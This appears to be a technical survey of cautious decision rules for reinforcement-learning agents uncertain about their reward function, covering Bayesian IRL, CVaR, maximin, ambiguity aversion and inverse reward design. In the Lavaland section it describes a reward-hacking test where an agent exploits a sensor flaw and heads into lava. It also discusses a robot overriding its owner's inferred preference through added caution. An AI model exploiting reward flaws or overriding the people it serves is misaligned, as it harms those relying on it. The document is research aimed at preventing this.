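# Cautious decision rules for an agent uncertain about its reward function: percentile, conditional value at risk, soft-min and distributionally robust criteria

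## The decision problem: one policy, many possible reward functions

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each action, and tries to maximize the total. The reward function, which assigns rewards to situations and actions, defines the task. Textbooks assume the agent is given this function, but in most real applications nobody can write it down with confidence. Instead, a designer supplies an approximation, or an algorithm infers one from what people do and prefer. Either way, several reward functions remain plausible, and a careful agent represents this uncertainty as a probability distribution over them.

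The agent still has to choose one policy. A policy that does very well under most of the candidate reward functions may do terribly under the rest, and there is more than one defensible way to weigh these outcomes against each other. The agent can choose the policy with the best average result across the candidates, or the one whose worst result is least bad. Researchers have also proposed many rules between these two, often using mathematics from finance, where investors have long weighed average gains against rare, heavy losses.

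### Policies, occupancies and returns

The standard model of the environment is the Markov decision process (MDP). In the notation of *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020), it consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function P that gives the probability of each next state, a distribution p₀ over starting states, a reward function r(s, a), and a discount factor γ in [0, 1). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy π gives each state a probability distribution over actions. Discounting multiplies a reward that arrives t steps from now by γ^t, so with γ = 0.9 a reward of 1 ten steps ahead counts for about 0.35.

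The return of a policy under a given reward function is its expected total discounted reward:

ρ(π, r) = E[ Σₜ γ^t r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

There is a second way to write this quantity, and much of the later mathematics rests on it. Let u(s, a) be the expected discounted number of times that the policy takes action a in state s. This is the state-action occupancy. Its entries add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9, and they record how the policy spreads its time over the environment. Multiplying each entry by the matching reward and adding up gives the return again:

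ρ(π, r) = Σ u(s, a) r(s, a) = u · r

The occupancy u depends on the policy and the transitions, but not on the reward function. An agent with a thousand candidate reward functions can therefore compute u once and take its inner product with each. Where the state space is too large to list, Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, similarly score the same recorded runs under every candidate, which requires computation but no further interaction with the environment.

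Occupancies also turn the choice of a policy into a problem of geometry. A vector u belongs to some policy exactly when it is non-negative and satisfies the flow constraints

Σₐ (I − γPₐᵀ) uᵃ = p₀

where I is the identity matrix, Pₐ the matrix of transition probabilities under action a, and uᵃ the part of u that concerns action a. In words, the discounted visits to a state must equal the visits that start there plus those that flow in from elsewhere. These constraints are linear, so with a known reward function the best policy solves a linear program. Dividing u(s, a) by the total for state s recovers the probability with which the policy takes a in s.

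The reward often depends on a few features of the situation, such as the type of ground underfoot. If r = Φw, with Φ a table of features and w a vector of weights, then the return is μ · w, where μ = Φᵀu is the expected total of each feature under the policy. Uncertainty about the reward function then becomes uncertainty about w.

### Where the candidate reward functions come from

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers an expert's reward function from its behaviour. The early algorithms returned a single reward function, but Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), objected that the typical problem contains too little information to identify one. In their four-state illustration, the expert keeps steering back to one state, from which it either moves at random to one of two others or stays where it is. This behaviour has three possible explanations,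 because the expert may value that state itself or either of the two that can follow it.

More data would reduce the agent's uncertainty only up to a point. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) attribute the uncertainty both to the limited number of demonstrations and to the fact that different reward functions can explain the same behaviour equally well, even with unlimited demonstrations. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) makes the same point about preferences, since no number of comparisons can distinguish two reward functions that rank all trajectories alike. This ambiguity is harmless in a given application unless the agent encounters a situation where the compatible reward functions lead to different outcomes.

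Bayesian IRL keeps all the candidates and weights them. It starts from a prior distribution P(R) and assumes that the expert chooses well but imperfectly:

P(a | s, R) = exp(β Q*(s, a; R)) / Σ_b exp(β Q*(s, b; R))

Here Q*(s, a; R) is the return from taking a in s and acting optimally afterwards, and β represents confidence in the expert's skill. At β = 0 the expert picks at random, so its actions carry no information about R. At β = 1 the expert is about 7.4 times as likely to pick an action as one whose Q* is 2 lower. Multiplying these probabilities over all demonstrated actions D gives P(D | R), and Bayes' theorem then gives the reward posterior, P(R | D) ∝ P(D | R) P(R).

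The same scheme can use other evidence, such as preference comparisons, in which a person picks the better of two trajectories. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring trajectory j to trajectory i is exp(βRⱼ) / (exp(βRᵢ) + exp(βRⱼ)), where Rᵢ and Rⱼ are the total rewards of the two. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats a hand-written reward function, the proxy, as evidence about what its designer wanted.

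None of these posteriors has a convenient formula, and normalizing them would require summing over all possible reward functions. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) sampling avoids this sum. It moves from one reward function to another, and each move is determined using the ratio of two posterior densities, in which the unknown normalizing constant cancels. The output is a list of N reward functions, each usually with weight 1/N.

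The type of evidence limits how long the list can be. With demonstrations, each new proposal requires computing optimal values, by solving a planning problem or at least updating an old solution. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports MCMC runs of 200, 500 and 1,000 steps in its three environments, after a warm-up, with every other sample kept. Preference comparisons require only the predicted total rewards of recorded trajectories, with no planning. Brown, Coleman and colleagues also froze all but the last layer of their reward network, which let them draw 100,000 samples in five minutes on a laptop for Atari games. The number of samples matters for any cautious rule because the rule depends on the bad end of the list, and the worst 5 per cent of 100 samples is only five reward functions.

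Bajgar and colleagues instead reduce the computation by fitting a Gaussian approximation to the posterior over optimal Q-values and deriving the rewards from it. This allowed them to train Bayesian IRL on raw pixels for the first time. The shape of the approximate posterior, including its tails, is therefore partly the modeller's choice.

### Uncertainty about the objective and uncertainty about events

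For a fixed policy, the return depends on the reward function, so the posterior over reward functions gives a distribution over returns. The spread in this distribution comes from the agent's ignorance of its objective. Statisticians call uncertainty from lack of knowledge epistemic, and uncertainty from chance events, such as a die roll, aleatoric.

Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish these two sources of variation with a pair of experiments. In the first, the experimenter runs the same policy many times in a single MDP, and the total reward varies between runs because the transitions and rewards are random. In the second, the experimenter draws many MDPs from the posterior, runs the policy repeatedly in each, and records only the average for each MDP. Averaging removes the randomness within each MDP, so the remaining differences between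 the averages reflect uncertainty about which MDP is the true one.

The distinction changes what a cautious agent optimises. Eriksson and Dimitrakakis (2019), in *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, express caution through a concave utility function U, which counts losses more heavily than equal gains. Write G for the total reward of a single run. Adapted to unknown rewards, their two objectives are:

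- aleatoric: maximise E_R[ E[ U(G) ] ]
- epistemic: maximise E_R[ U( E[G] ) ]

The inner expectation is over chance in the environment and the outer one is over the posterior. Suppose a policy wins 10 or loses 10 on a coin toss, whichever reward function is true. The first objective penalizes this policy, but the second does not, because the policy's expected return is 0 under every candidate reward function.

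Most risk-averse reinforcement learning addresses chance events. Javed and colleagues describe the earlier work as dealing with a known reward function and random transitions. Later work has kept this focus; for example, *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines risk as arising from "inherent uncertainty in the environment". Algorithms for this kind of risk often use the same formulas as the rules for reward uncertainty, so the two literatures are easy to confuse, but they offer little protection when the risk comes from errors or gaps in the agent's knowledge.

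In an experiment from *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026), a simulated car can take a short route across three hazardous cells, where it crashes in about 27 per cent of drives, or a longer safe one. It plans from a fixed dataset that may contain few observations of the hazardous cells. One agent optimised its average result over the worst cases, using its best estimate of the crash probability. When the data contained no crashes, that estimate was zero, so its worst cases included no crashes and it took the hazardous route. A second agent had the same objective but considered every crash probability compatible with the data, and it never crashed. The unknown here was a fact about the environment, but an agent that relied on a single best estimate of an unknown reward would fail in the same way, because being cautious under that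 estimate doesn't protect against the estimate being wrong.

A third body of work does treat epistemic uncertainty, but about transitions rather than rewards. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues, 2026) gives a single description of many of these models: draw the transition probabilities at random, compute the policy's return for each draw, and summarise the resulting distribution by a single number. The same description covers unknown rewards, and the computation is often easier because the policy's occupancy u doesn't change with the rewards, as it does with the transitions, and the return is linear in u.

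### A running example

A delivery robot has to cross a yard, part of which has a surface that never appeared in its demonstrations. The reward posterior consists of ten equally likely reward functions. All ten give a reward of 20 for a delivery and −1 for each step. Nine of them add no penalty for the unfamiliar surface. The tenth subtracts a further 5 for every step on it, because the robot does damage there. The trip is short, so discounting can be ignored.

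The robot has three routes. The shortcut takes 10 steps, all on the strange surface. The careful shortcut takes 14 steps, 3 of them on the surface. The detour takes 16 steps and avoids the surface. Under the tenth reward function, for instance, the careful shortcut returns 20 − 14 − 15 = −9.

| Route | Return under nine reward functions | Return under the tenth | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
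| Shortcut | 10 | −40 | 5 | −40 |
| Careful shortcut | 6 | −9 | 4.5 | −9 |
| Detour | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

An agent that maximises the mean takes the shortcut, and one that maximises the minimum takes the detour. Neither chooses the careful shortcut, although its mean return is only half a point lower than the shortcut's and its worst result is −9 rather than −40. The robot cannot match the careful shortcut by randomising between the other two. Taking the shortcut a third of the time and the detour otherwise also returns 6 on average under the nine reward functions, but about −10.7 under the tenth.

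Movement in this yard is deterministic, so there is no aleatoric risk under any one reward function. A robot that had settled on one of the nine would value the shortcut at a guaranteed 10, and aversion to bad luck would not change its choice. Repeating the trip does not average out the risk either. If the −40 were a matter of chance, a thousand trips would include about a hundred bad ones and the average would be near 5. But the −40 depends on which reward function is true, so a robot that learns nothing on the way has either a thousand bad trips or none, and all the robots in a fleet that shares one posterior make the same mistake.

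Several families of rules fall between maximising the mean return and maximising the minimum. A percentile rule, or value at risk, maximises the return that a policy reaches with a chosen posterior probability α, the confidence level. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) averages the returns over the worst 1 − α share of the posterior, and some authors combine it with the mean. The soft-min, or entropic risk, averages over the whole posterior but gives low returns extra weight. Distributionally robust optimisation allows for errors in the posterior by optimising for the least favourable distribution in a set around it. Some researchers judge a policy by its raw return and others by its shortfall against a reference policy, which can reverse a ranking. They can apply caution at each step, over a whole trajectory or once for the entire policy. Researchers also disagree about whether to trust the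 far tail of a posterior built from a few hundred samples and a convenient prior, which matters because cautious rules depend on that tail. Someone must also decide how cautious to be, and Brown, Niekum and Petrik would choose different settings for a car that meets an unknown object on the road and a vacuum cleaner that meets an unknown pattern on the floor.

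## The case for maximising expected reward

The most direct way to act on a reward posterior is to maximise expected reward under it. Brown and colleagues call some earlier work on learning from demonstrations risk-neutral because it aimed only to perform well in expectation over the demonstrator's possible reward functions. This rule takes little computation. The best-known axioms of rational choice also support it, whereas most cautious rules violate them.

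### Only the mean reward matters

Let r̄ be the mean reward function, which assigns to each state and action the average of the candidates' rewards, weighted by posterior probability. A policy's occupancy u is the same under every candidate, so

E[ρ(π, r)] = E[u · r] = u · E[r] = u · r̄ = ρ(π, r̄)

The second step uses only the linearity of expectation. The left side is the policy's expected return over the posterior, and the right side is its return in an ordinary MDP with the single reward function r̄. The two are equal for every policy, so the same policies maximise both. The posterior's variance, its tails and the correlations between rewards in different states therefore don't affect which policies are optimal.

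Ramachandran and Amir proved the result in terms of policy loss, the gap between the best achievable value under the true reward function and the value the policy achieves. The best achievable value doesn't depend on the policy, so minimising the expected gap is equivalent to maximising expected return. They state the theorem for every p-norm of the losses across starting states, but linearity proves it only for p = 1, where the losses add up. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) uses the same equivalence to show that a method that learns to predict the mean reward function will, with enough data and under its assumptions, produce optimal policies for the whole posterior. The reduction holds even when the posterior itself is uncertain. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, consider a set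 of possible distributions over reward functions and show that each one matters only through its mean.

In the delivery robot's yard, the mean reward function r̄ subtracts 0.5 for each step on the unfamiliar surface, which is one tenth of the penalty under the tenth reward function. The shortcut's return under r̄ is 20 − 10 − 5 = 5, the same as its mean return over the ten candidates. A standard planner can find this route in one run, however many samples the posterior contains.

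Hadfield-Menell and colleagues decided against planning with the mean because it ignores the uncertainty that their method recovers. This complaint is only half right, because the mean does include possible damage, weighted by its probability. Suppose the tenth reward function subtracts d for each step on the surface. The mean returns are then 10 − d for the shortcut, 6 − 0.3d for the careful shortcut and 4 for the detour. The robot takes the shortcut when d is below about 5.7, the careful shortcut when d is between about 5.7 and 6.7, and the detour when d is higher. A risk-neutral robot can therefore avoid a surface that is probably harmless, but it never counts a possible loss for more than its size times its probability.

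Replacing the posterior by r̄ assumes that the agent learns nothing more about its objective while it acts. In *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022), a human reveals the true reward function after a delay, so the agent's later actions can depend on it. Suppose the delivery robot could use one step to ask whether the surface is fragile. It would then take the shortcut in nine cases out of ten and the detour in the other, for a mean return of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 − 1 = 8.4. A planner that treats r̄ as settled has no reason to ask, and its mean return is 5. The simplification is at fault, because an agent that maximises expected return and includes future answers in its plan would ask.

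### Independence and the sure-thing principle

The theoretical support for expected values comes from a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. It concerns preferences between lotteries, which assign probabilities to outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists four axioms. A person must be able to compare any two lotteries (completeness), without preferences that run in circles (transitivity). A lottery that ranks between two others must be exactly as good as some mixture of them (continuity). The fourth axiom, independence, concerns mixtures with a third lottery:

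L₁ ≽ L₂ if and only if {L₁, p; L₃, 1 − p} ≽ {L₂, p; L₃, 1 − p}

Here ≽ means "at least as good as", and the braces describe a lottery that yields L₁ (or L₂) with probability p and L₃ otherwise. *Additive consistency of risk measures and its application to risk-averse routing* (2013) illustrates the axiom with a driver who prefers route X to route Y. She must cross a bridge to reach the junction where the routes split, and if the bridge is closed, she has to take a long detour. The possible closure affects both plans equally, so she should still prefer the plan with X.

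Anyone who satisfies the four axioms ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function. Leonard Savage (1954) derived a similar result for cases where the probabilities are not given. His counterpart to independence is the sure-thing principle: if two acts have the same consequences outside some event, the choice between them should depend only on their consequences within it. Applied to a reward posterior, the principle requires an agent choosing between two policies to ignore every reward function under which they have the same return.

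CVaR violates this requirement. Suppose the robot must choose between routes F and G, whose returns differ only under the ninth and tenth of ten equally likely reward functions. The first eight value urgent parcels more than ordinary ones, while the ninth and tenth value both equally. The robot maximises its average return over the worst two reward functions, which is CVaR at α = 0.8.

| Parcel and route | Return under the first eight | Under the ninth | Under the tenth | Mean | CVaR |
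|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent, F | 20 | 12 | 0 | 17.2 | 6 |
| Urgent, G | 20 | 5 | 5 | 17.0 | 5 |
| Ordinary, F | 4 | 12 | 0 | 4.4 | 2 |
| Ordinary, G | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4.2 | 4 |

The robot takes F with an urgent parcel and G with an ordinary one, although the type of parcel does not affect how the routes compare under any reward function. F's mean return is 0.2 higher in both cases. The robot's choices also violate independence, since each row is a mixture of a return common to both routes, with probability 0.8, and a smaller lottery that depends on the route.

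Maximin violates independence more plainly. In the original yard, a robot using maximin strictly prefers the detour. If we add an eleventh reward function, however improbable, under which every route returns −50, all three routes have the same minimum and the robot becomes indifferent between them.

These axioms allow some cautious rules. The soft-min ranks policies by the expected value of −exp(−return/τ), which is an expected utility, so it satisfies independence for lotteries over returns. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem shows that a rational agent maximises the expectation of *some* function of the return. The case for maximising expected return also needs the premise that the return already measures utility.

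### Whether the reward already contains the risk aversion

That premise leads to the double-counting objection. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, illustrate ordinary risk aversion with a choice between a 50 per cent chance of $2,000,000 and a certain $900,000. Most people take the certain sum, which economists explain with a concave utility function, where the second million adds less utility than the first. Von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities therefore already reflect a person's willingness to gamble, and a further penalty for risk would count the same aversion twice.

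Suppose the robot owner's utility is the square root of the money she receives. The gamble is then worth as much to her as a guaranteed $500,000, so she would choose it over a guaranteed $400,000. A robot that learns her utilities correctly, but then takes their square roots to be cautious, values the gamble at $125,000. It therefore accepts the $400,000 on her behalf, overriding a preference it had correctly inferred.

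This example concerns chance events under one known utility function. No single candidate reward function includes an attitude to being wrong about which candidate is true, so the objection needs another step to cover reward uncertainty. A theorem by John Harsanyi (1955), which Skalse and Abate summarise, can supply that step. Harsanyi considered a group whose members each have a utility function. He showed that if the group also maximises the expectation of some utility function, and is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is, then its utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities. If candidate reward functions take the place of the members, an agent that satisfies both conditions must maximise a weighted mean reward.

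Almost every cautious rule, including the soft-min, fails the first condition when the lotteries are over what the agent does. Suppose the robot can cross a second yard on gravel or turf, and each is equally likely to be the fragile one. The return is −40 on the fragile surface and 10 on the other. If the robot tosses a coin to choose its path, its expected return is −15 whichever surface is fragile. Maximin, CVaR and the soft-min all strictly prefer the coin toss to either path, whereas an expected-utility maximiser never prefers a toss between two options to both of them. Once the coin has landed, the robot faces the same exposure that the toss was meant to avoid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a proof by Peter Hammond (1988) that people who depart from expected utility will, over time, either be inconsistent or stop judging acts by their consequences alone. This is the problem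 of dynamic consistency.

The double-counting objection is strongest when the learned rewards are von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. Bayesian IRL comes close to this, because it models the expert as maximising expected total reward, so her attitude to chance events affects the rewards it infers. When people compare recorded trajectories, however, they aren't choosing between gambles. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the difference between two rewards reflects how consistently people prefer one trajectory to the other, which need not match the risks they would take to get it. A designer who writes a proxy by hand may never have thought about gambles. In both cases, a concave adjustment could be the first step that accounts for risk.

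Harsanyi's theorem also leaves the weights open. A von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function has no natural unit, so multiplying one candidate by 2 doubles its influence on the mean without changing the preferences it represents. Doubling the tenth reward function in the original yard gives the detour the highest mean return, at 4.4, and the shortcut the lowest, at 1. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, which treats ethical theories as competing reward functions, describes the trade-off between incomparable rewards as an open technical problem. This problem also affects cautious rules, so it weakens the claim that the mean is neutral but does not favour any particular alternative.

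### Ambiguity as a reason for caution

Another reply is that expected utility is right for chance events, but that ignorance of the objective is not the same kind of thing. Denœux reports in *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2019) that expected utility is widely accepted as a norm when the probabilities are known. For cases where they aren't, critics have questioned Savage's axioms, and Daniel Ellsberg's experiments showed people violating the sure-thing principle.

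Ellsberg's best-known problem uses an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Most people would rather bet on red than on black. If yellow also wins in both bets, most switch and prefer "black or yellow", which has a known chance of two in three. Adding yellow changes both bets in the same way, so by the sure-thing principle it should not affect which one people prefer. People seem to prefer known probabilities to unknown ones, an attitude called ambiguity aversion. This doesn't prove that they should, but many stand by their choices when they see the conflict with the principle.

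Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, gave this attitude an axiomatic basis. They kept independence only for mixtures with a constant act, one whose outcome is equally good in every state of the world. They added an axiom of uncertainty aversion: if two acts are equally good, a mixture of them is at least as good as either. Together with standard conditions, Gilboa and Schmeidler proved, these axioms hold exactly when the person has a utility function u and a set C of probability distributions, and ranks each act f by its lowest expected utility within the set:

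min over P in C of E_P[ u(f) ]

If the reward functions are treated as states of the world, uncertainty aversion favours mixtures like the robot's coin toss between gravel and turf. The toss is a hedge, because each path does well under reward functions where the other does badly. If C contains a single distribution, the rule is to maximise ordinary expected utility.

Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji (2005) proposed a smooth alternative. It takes the expected utility under each possible model of the world, applies a function φ to each, and averages the results over the models. A concave φ represents aversion to ambiguity, and a linear φ reduces the rule to expected utility. Eriksson and Dimitrakakis's epistemic objective has this form, with reward functions in place of models. The double-counting objection is much weaker here, because the utility function u represents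 the attitude to risk and φ separately represents the attitude to ambiguity.

A Bayesian agent with a precise posterior can still count as facing ambiguity, depending on where its probabilities come from. In the original yard, no demonstration touched the unfamiliar surface, so all ten reward functions explain the demonstrations equally well and Bayes' theorem leaves their relative weights unchanged. The tenth reward function's probability of 0.1 is therefore an assumption that someone made before seeing any evidence. If every value between 1 in 20 and 1 in 8 were equally defensible, the lowest mean returns would be 3.75 for the shortcut, 4.125 for the careful shortcut and 4 for the detour, so Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule would choose the careful shortcut. A Bayesian can reply that picking the range takes as much judgement as picking a number, and that a robot with a prior of 1 in 8 would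 have chosen the same route anyway. That reply is fair in the first yard, but it doesn't extend to the second, where no single prior could make the robot prefer the coin toss.

CVaR has its own axiomatic defence, which relies on a weaker axiom called comonotonic independence. Two policies are comonotonic if their returns never move in opposite directions from one reward function to another. *Choquet rank-dependent utility with an exogenous unambiguous source* (2025) explains that mixing such policies can't hedge. Comonotonic independence applies the independence requirement only to these policies. According to *Distortion Risk Measures and Elicitability* (2014), this axiom and a few regularity conditions characterise the distortion risk measures, which weight each result by its rank and include CVaR. In the parcel example, changing the parcel moved eight reward functions from the top of the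 ranking to near the bottom, and the weaker axiom permits the reversal that followed. Whether CVaR is irrational therefore depends on which version of independence one accepts, and the stronger version is hard to defend to someone who thinks hedging against ignorance has value.

### Whether a cautious rule can be written as one reward function

Skalse and Abate show that a designer usually cannot keep ordinary reinforcement learning and build the caution into the reward function. They consider an agent with k reward functions, and define an objective as any ranking of policies based on the k expected returns J₁, …, J_k. A single reward function R expresses the objective if it gives the same ranking of policies, with the states, actions, transitions, starting distribution and discount factor unchanged. R must be Markovian, meaning that it depends only on the current state and action. Their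 first theorem is that if any such R exists, then some weighted sum w₁R₁ + … + w_kR_k also expresses the objective. This is because the return under R and each Jᵢ are linear in the occupancy u, and a linear function of u that depends on u only through the Jᵢ must be a weighted sum of them.

The theorem applies to a posterior of N samples, with the samples as the reward functions. Expected return is a weighted sum, so the single reward function r̄ expresses it. No single reward function expresses maximin unless one sample gives the lowest return for every policy. Skalse and Abate also consider an objective that counts how many reward functions give a return that reaches a threshold. With the same threshold for all samples, this objective ranks policies by the posterior probability of an adequate return, much as a percentile rule does. No single reward function expresses it if, under some sample,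 some policies reach the threshold and others don't. A general corollary shows the same for any objective that isn't equivalent to a weighted sum, which includes CVaR and the soft-min in all but special cases.

The first yard is one of the special cases. The tenth reward function never gives a higher return than the others, so maximin is equivalent to maximising the return under that function alone, and CVaR at α = 0.8 is equivalent to a penalty of 2.5 for each step on the surface. No single reward function can replace these criteria in the yard with gravel and turf, because the worst case there depends on the path.

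Their second theorem concerns aleatoric risk, which comes from chance events under a known reward function, so it doesn't bear directly on rules for an unknown reward. If two reward functions rank all infinite trajectories alike and γ is at least 0.5, the returns of one are a positive multiple of the other's plus a constant. No reward function can therefore reproduce the logarithm or exponential of another's return. The theorem covers every sequence of states and actions, including those that a given environment makes impossible. In a tree-shaped environment, where each path has its own endpoint, a designer can attach any transformed value to the endpoints, but the resulting reward function won't carry over to another environment.

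Neither theorem rules out a single reward function that has the right *optimal* policy. Skalse and Abate require the reward function to match the whole ranking of policies because learning algorithms rarely reach the optimum in complex environments. A reward function that gives 0 for the actions a policy takes and −1 for all others makes any deterministic policy that ignores the past optimal, but the designer has to know the policy first. For maximin, CVaR and the soft-min, which are concave in the returns, the best policy also maximises some reweighted mean reward, though possibly in a tie with others. In the yard with gravel and turf, the right weights are equal and both paths tie with the coin toss, so an agent trained on that reward function would have no reason to prefer the coin toss.

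The theorems don't rule out learning cautious rules either. Skalse and Abate suggest following the gradient of any differentiable function of J₁, …, J_k, which requires an algorithm that tracks each return separately. A system that compresses its posterior into one reward model before training can't do this, and in most environments it can no longer follow a cautious rule.

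## Planning against the worst sampled reward: inverse reward design

Inverse reward design (IRD) keeps every sampled reward function and plans for the least favourable one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed it for agents whose designers write the reward function by hand, usually with particular situations in mind. In their example, an engineer wants a robot to reach a target across dirt and grass. She rewards it for arriving quickly and penalises it for crossing grass, which works well wherever she tests it. Later the robot encounters lava, which she never considered, so her reward function assigns lava an arbitrary value.

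IRD assumes that designers tend to choose proxies that produce truly good behaviour in the training environment, the one they had in mind. It assumes nothing about how the proxy performs elsewhere. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a similar source of uncertainty from the designer's side. The designer could specify her preferences exactly given enough time, but until she does, even she is unsure which specification represents them.

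### How a proxy counts as evidence

Let w̃ be the feature weights in the proxy and w a candidate for the true weights. The agent works out how a robot that nearly maximises the proxy would behave in the training environment, and records the expected total of each feature as φ̃. The probability that a designer with true weights w would write this proxy is then

P(w̃ | w) = exp(β w · φ̃) / Z(w)

where β represents the designer's skill. Multiplying by a prior P(w) gives the reward posterior, up to a constant. The proxy's weights affect the result only through φ̃, the behaviour they produce in training. If two candidates value all training behaviour alike, the evidence cannot separate them, even if one of them is exactly what the designer wrote.

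If the training environment contains no lava, the lava entry is zero in φ̃ and in the feature totals of every other possible behaviour. The likelihood is then the same for every lava weight, so the agent ignores the value the designer gave lava and relies on its prior, as the delivery robot had to for its unfamiliar surface. A reviewer of the paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues asked how to choose that prior, and the paper doesn't settle the question.

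Caution based on this posterior works only if the agent is uncertain where the proxy is wrong. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026), which penalizes actions when value estimates or human ratings disagree, explicitly assumes that the error in the reward is bounded by a function of the uncertainty. IRD can violate this assumption if the features are poorly chosen. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of encoding terrain by its red, green and blue values. Probably no linear function of these three values represents the true reward well, so every candidate could be wrong about the same terrain.

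### The normalizing constant

Z(w) sums exp(β w · φ) over every proxy the designer could have written, where φ describes the behaviour each would produce. Suppose there are only two proxies, one sending the robot over dirt and the other over grass, and β = 1. A candidate that assigns a reward of 2 to the dirt route and 1 to the grass route gives the first proxy a probability of e²/(e² + e), or about 0.73. A candidate that assigns rewards of 102 and 101 gives it the same probability. Without Z(w), the second candidate would seem e¹⁰⁰ times as likely, only because it assigns more reward to both routes.

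MCMC sampling still requires this constant, because Z(w) differs between candidates and doesn't cancel in the ratio. Computing it exactly would mean solving a planning problem for every possible proxy, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations.

One method draws a finite set of weight vectors, solves the planning problem once for each, and stores the resulting feature totals φᵢ. For a new candidate w, it replaces Z(w) by

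exp(β w · φ_w) + Σᵢ exp(β w · φᵢ)

where φ_w is the behaviour that is best under w itself. The extra term improved the results. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that this is because the largest term roughly determines a sum of exponentials, and φ_w by definition gives the largest. Each new candidate requires solving one planning problem.

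The other method adds up over trajectories instead of proxies:

Z(w) = ( ∫ exp(w · φ(ξ)) dξ )^β

This turns the problem into a standard form of inverse reinforcement learning. The robot infers the reward as if it had seen β demonstrations with average feature totals φ̃, so trusting the designer more is like having more demonstrations.

### Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then drew a set of weight vectors from the posterior and chose the trajectory with the best worst case:

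maximise over ξ: minᵢ wᵢ · φ(ξ)

In preliminary tests, a version that took the minimum over the sampled rewards separately at each step was substantially more robust. "Inverse Reward Design" also measures rewards relative to a reference point, because the worst case otherwise depends on each candidate reward function's zero point.

Their test environment, Lavaland, is a grid in which the robot moves up, down, left or right towards a target. The training map was 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass. The test maps were 66.5 per cent dirt, 28.5 per cent grass and 5 per cent lava. They measured the share of runs in which the robot entered at least one lava cell, and compared IRD with a robot that treated the proxy as the true reward.

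In the two simpler versions, the robot could observe useful indicators of terrain. The first tested for side effects. The robot had an indicator for lava, but the training map gave the designer no reason to set its weight carefully. The second tested for reward hacking, where an agent exploits a flaw in its reward function. Two sensors each reported whether a cell was dirt, grass or target, and they always agreed in training. On the test map, the first sensor reported lava as a target and the second reported it as grass. A robot that took its proxy reward literally would head for the lava if the proxy used the first sensor. Under IRD, a reward function that used the second sensor was just as likely, so the cautious robot went to a cell that both sensors reported as a target.

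The two harder versions replaced the indicators with random 50-dimensional observations, whose mean and variance depended on the terrain type. The designer intended a reward of 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, and forgot that lava might exist. In one version, the experimenters fitted a linear reward function to 1,000 observations of the three known terrains. In the other, they trained a classifier to sort cells into those three types and assigned the intended rewards to its outputs.

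IRD reduced entries into lava in the simpler versions, and the results with raw observations were similar. The classifier version was much harder for both robots. The classifier had no category for lava, so it labelled each lava cell as something else. If it labelled a third of them as targets, a map with ten lava cells would contain at least one false target 98 per cent of the time. IRD also did worse because its inference used the classified terrain, a non-linear transformation of the observations. It had to find a linear reward function that reproduced the designer's intended behaviour and estimate how uncertain that function was. With raw observations the proxy was already linear, so finding the function was much easier.

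These results show only that the method can work on small grids. The paper reports the shares in a bar chart and doesn't explain the error bars, which a reviewer had also asked about. More seriously, the experiment doesn't include a robot that maximises expected reward under the same posterior, so readers can't tell how much of the improvement came from the inference and how much from the caution. The caution probably mattered most when the terrain was entirely new. If the prior for the lava weight is symmetric about zero, its mean is zero, and a robot that maximises expected reward has no reason to go around the lava.

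### The number of samples as a hidden risk level

In a planner that uses the worst of N samples, N sets the level of caution. For a fixed policy with a continuous return distribution, ties have probability zero. If we draw N independent reward functions from the posterior and then one more, each of the N + 1 draws is equally likely to give the lowest return. The last draw therefore falls below the minimum of the first N with probability 1/(N + 1), which is also the expected share of the posterior that lies below that minimum.

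With 9 samples the expected share is 10 per cent, and with 99 it is 1 per cent. The sampled minimum is thus a noisy estimate of value at risk at a confidence level of about N/(N + 1). Hadfield-Menell makes the same connection, noting that the minimum lies around a low percentile that depends on the size of the set. The original paper doesn't give the number of samples used for planning, so the Lavaland robot's risk level is unknown.

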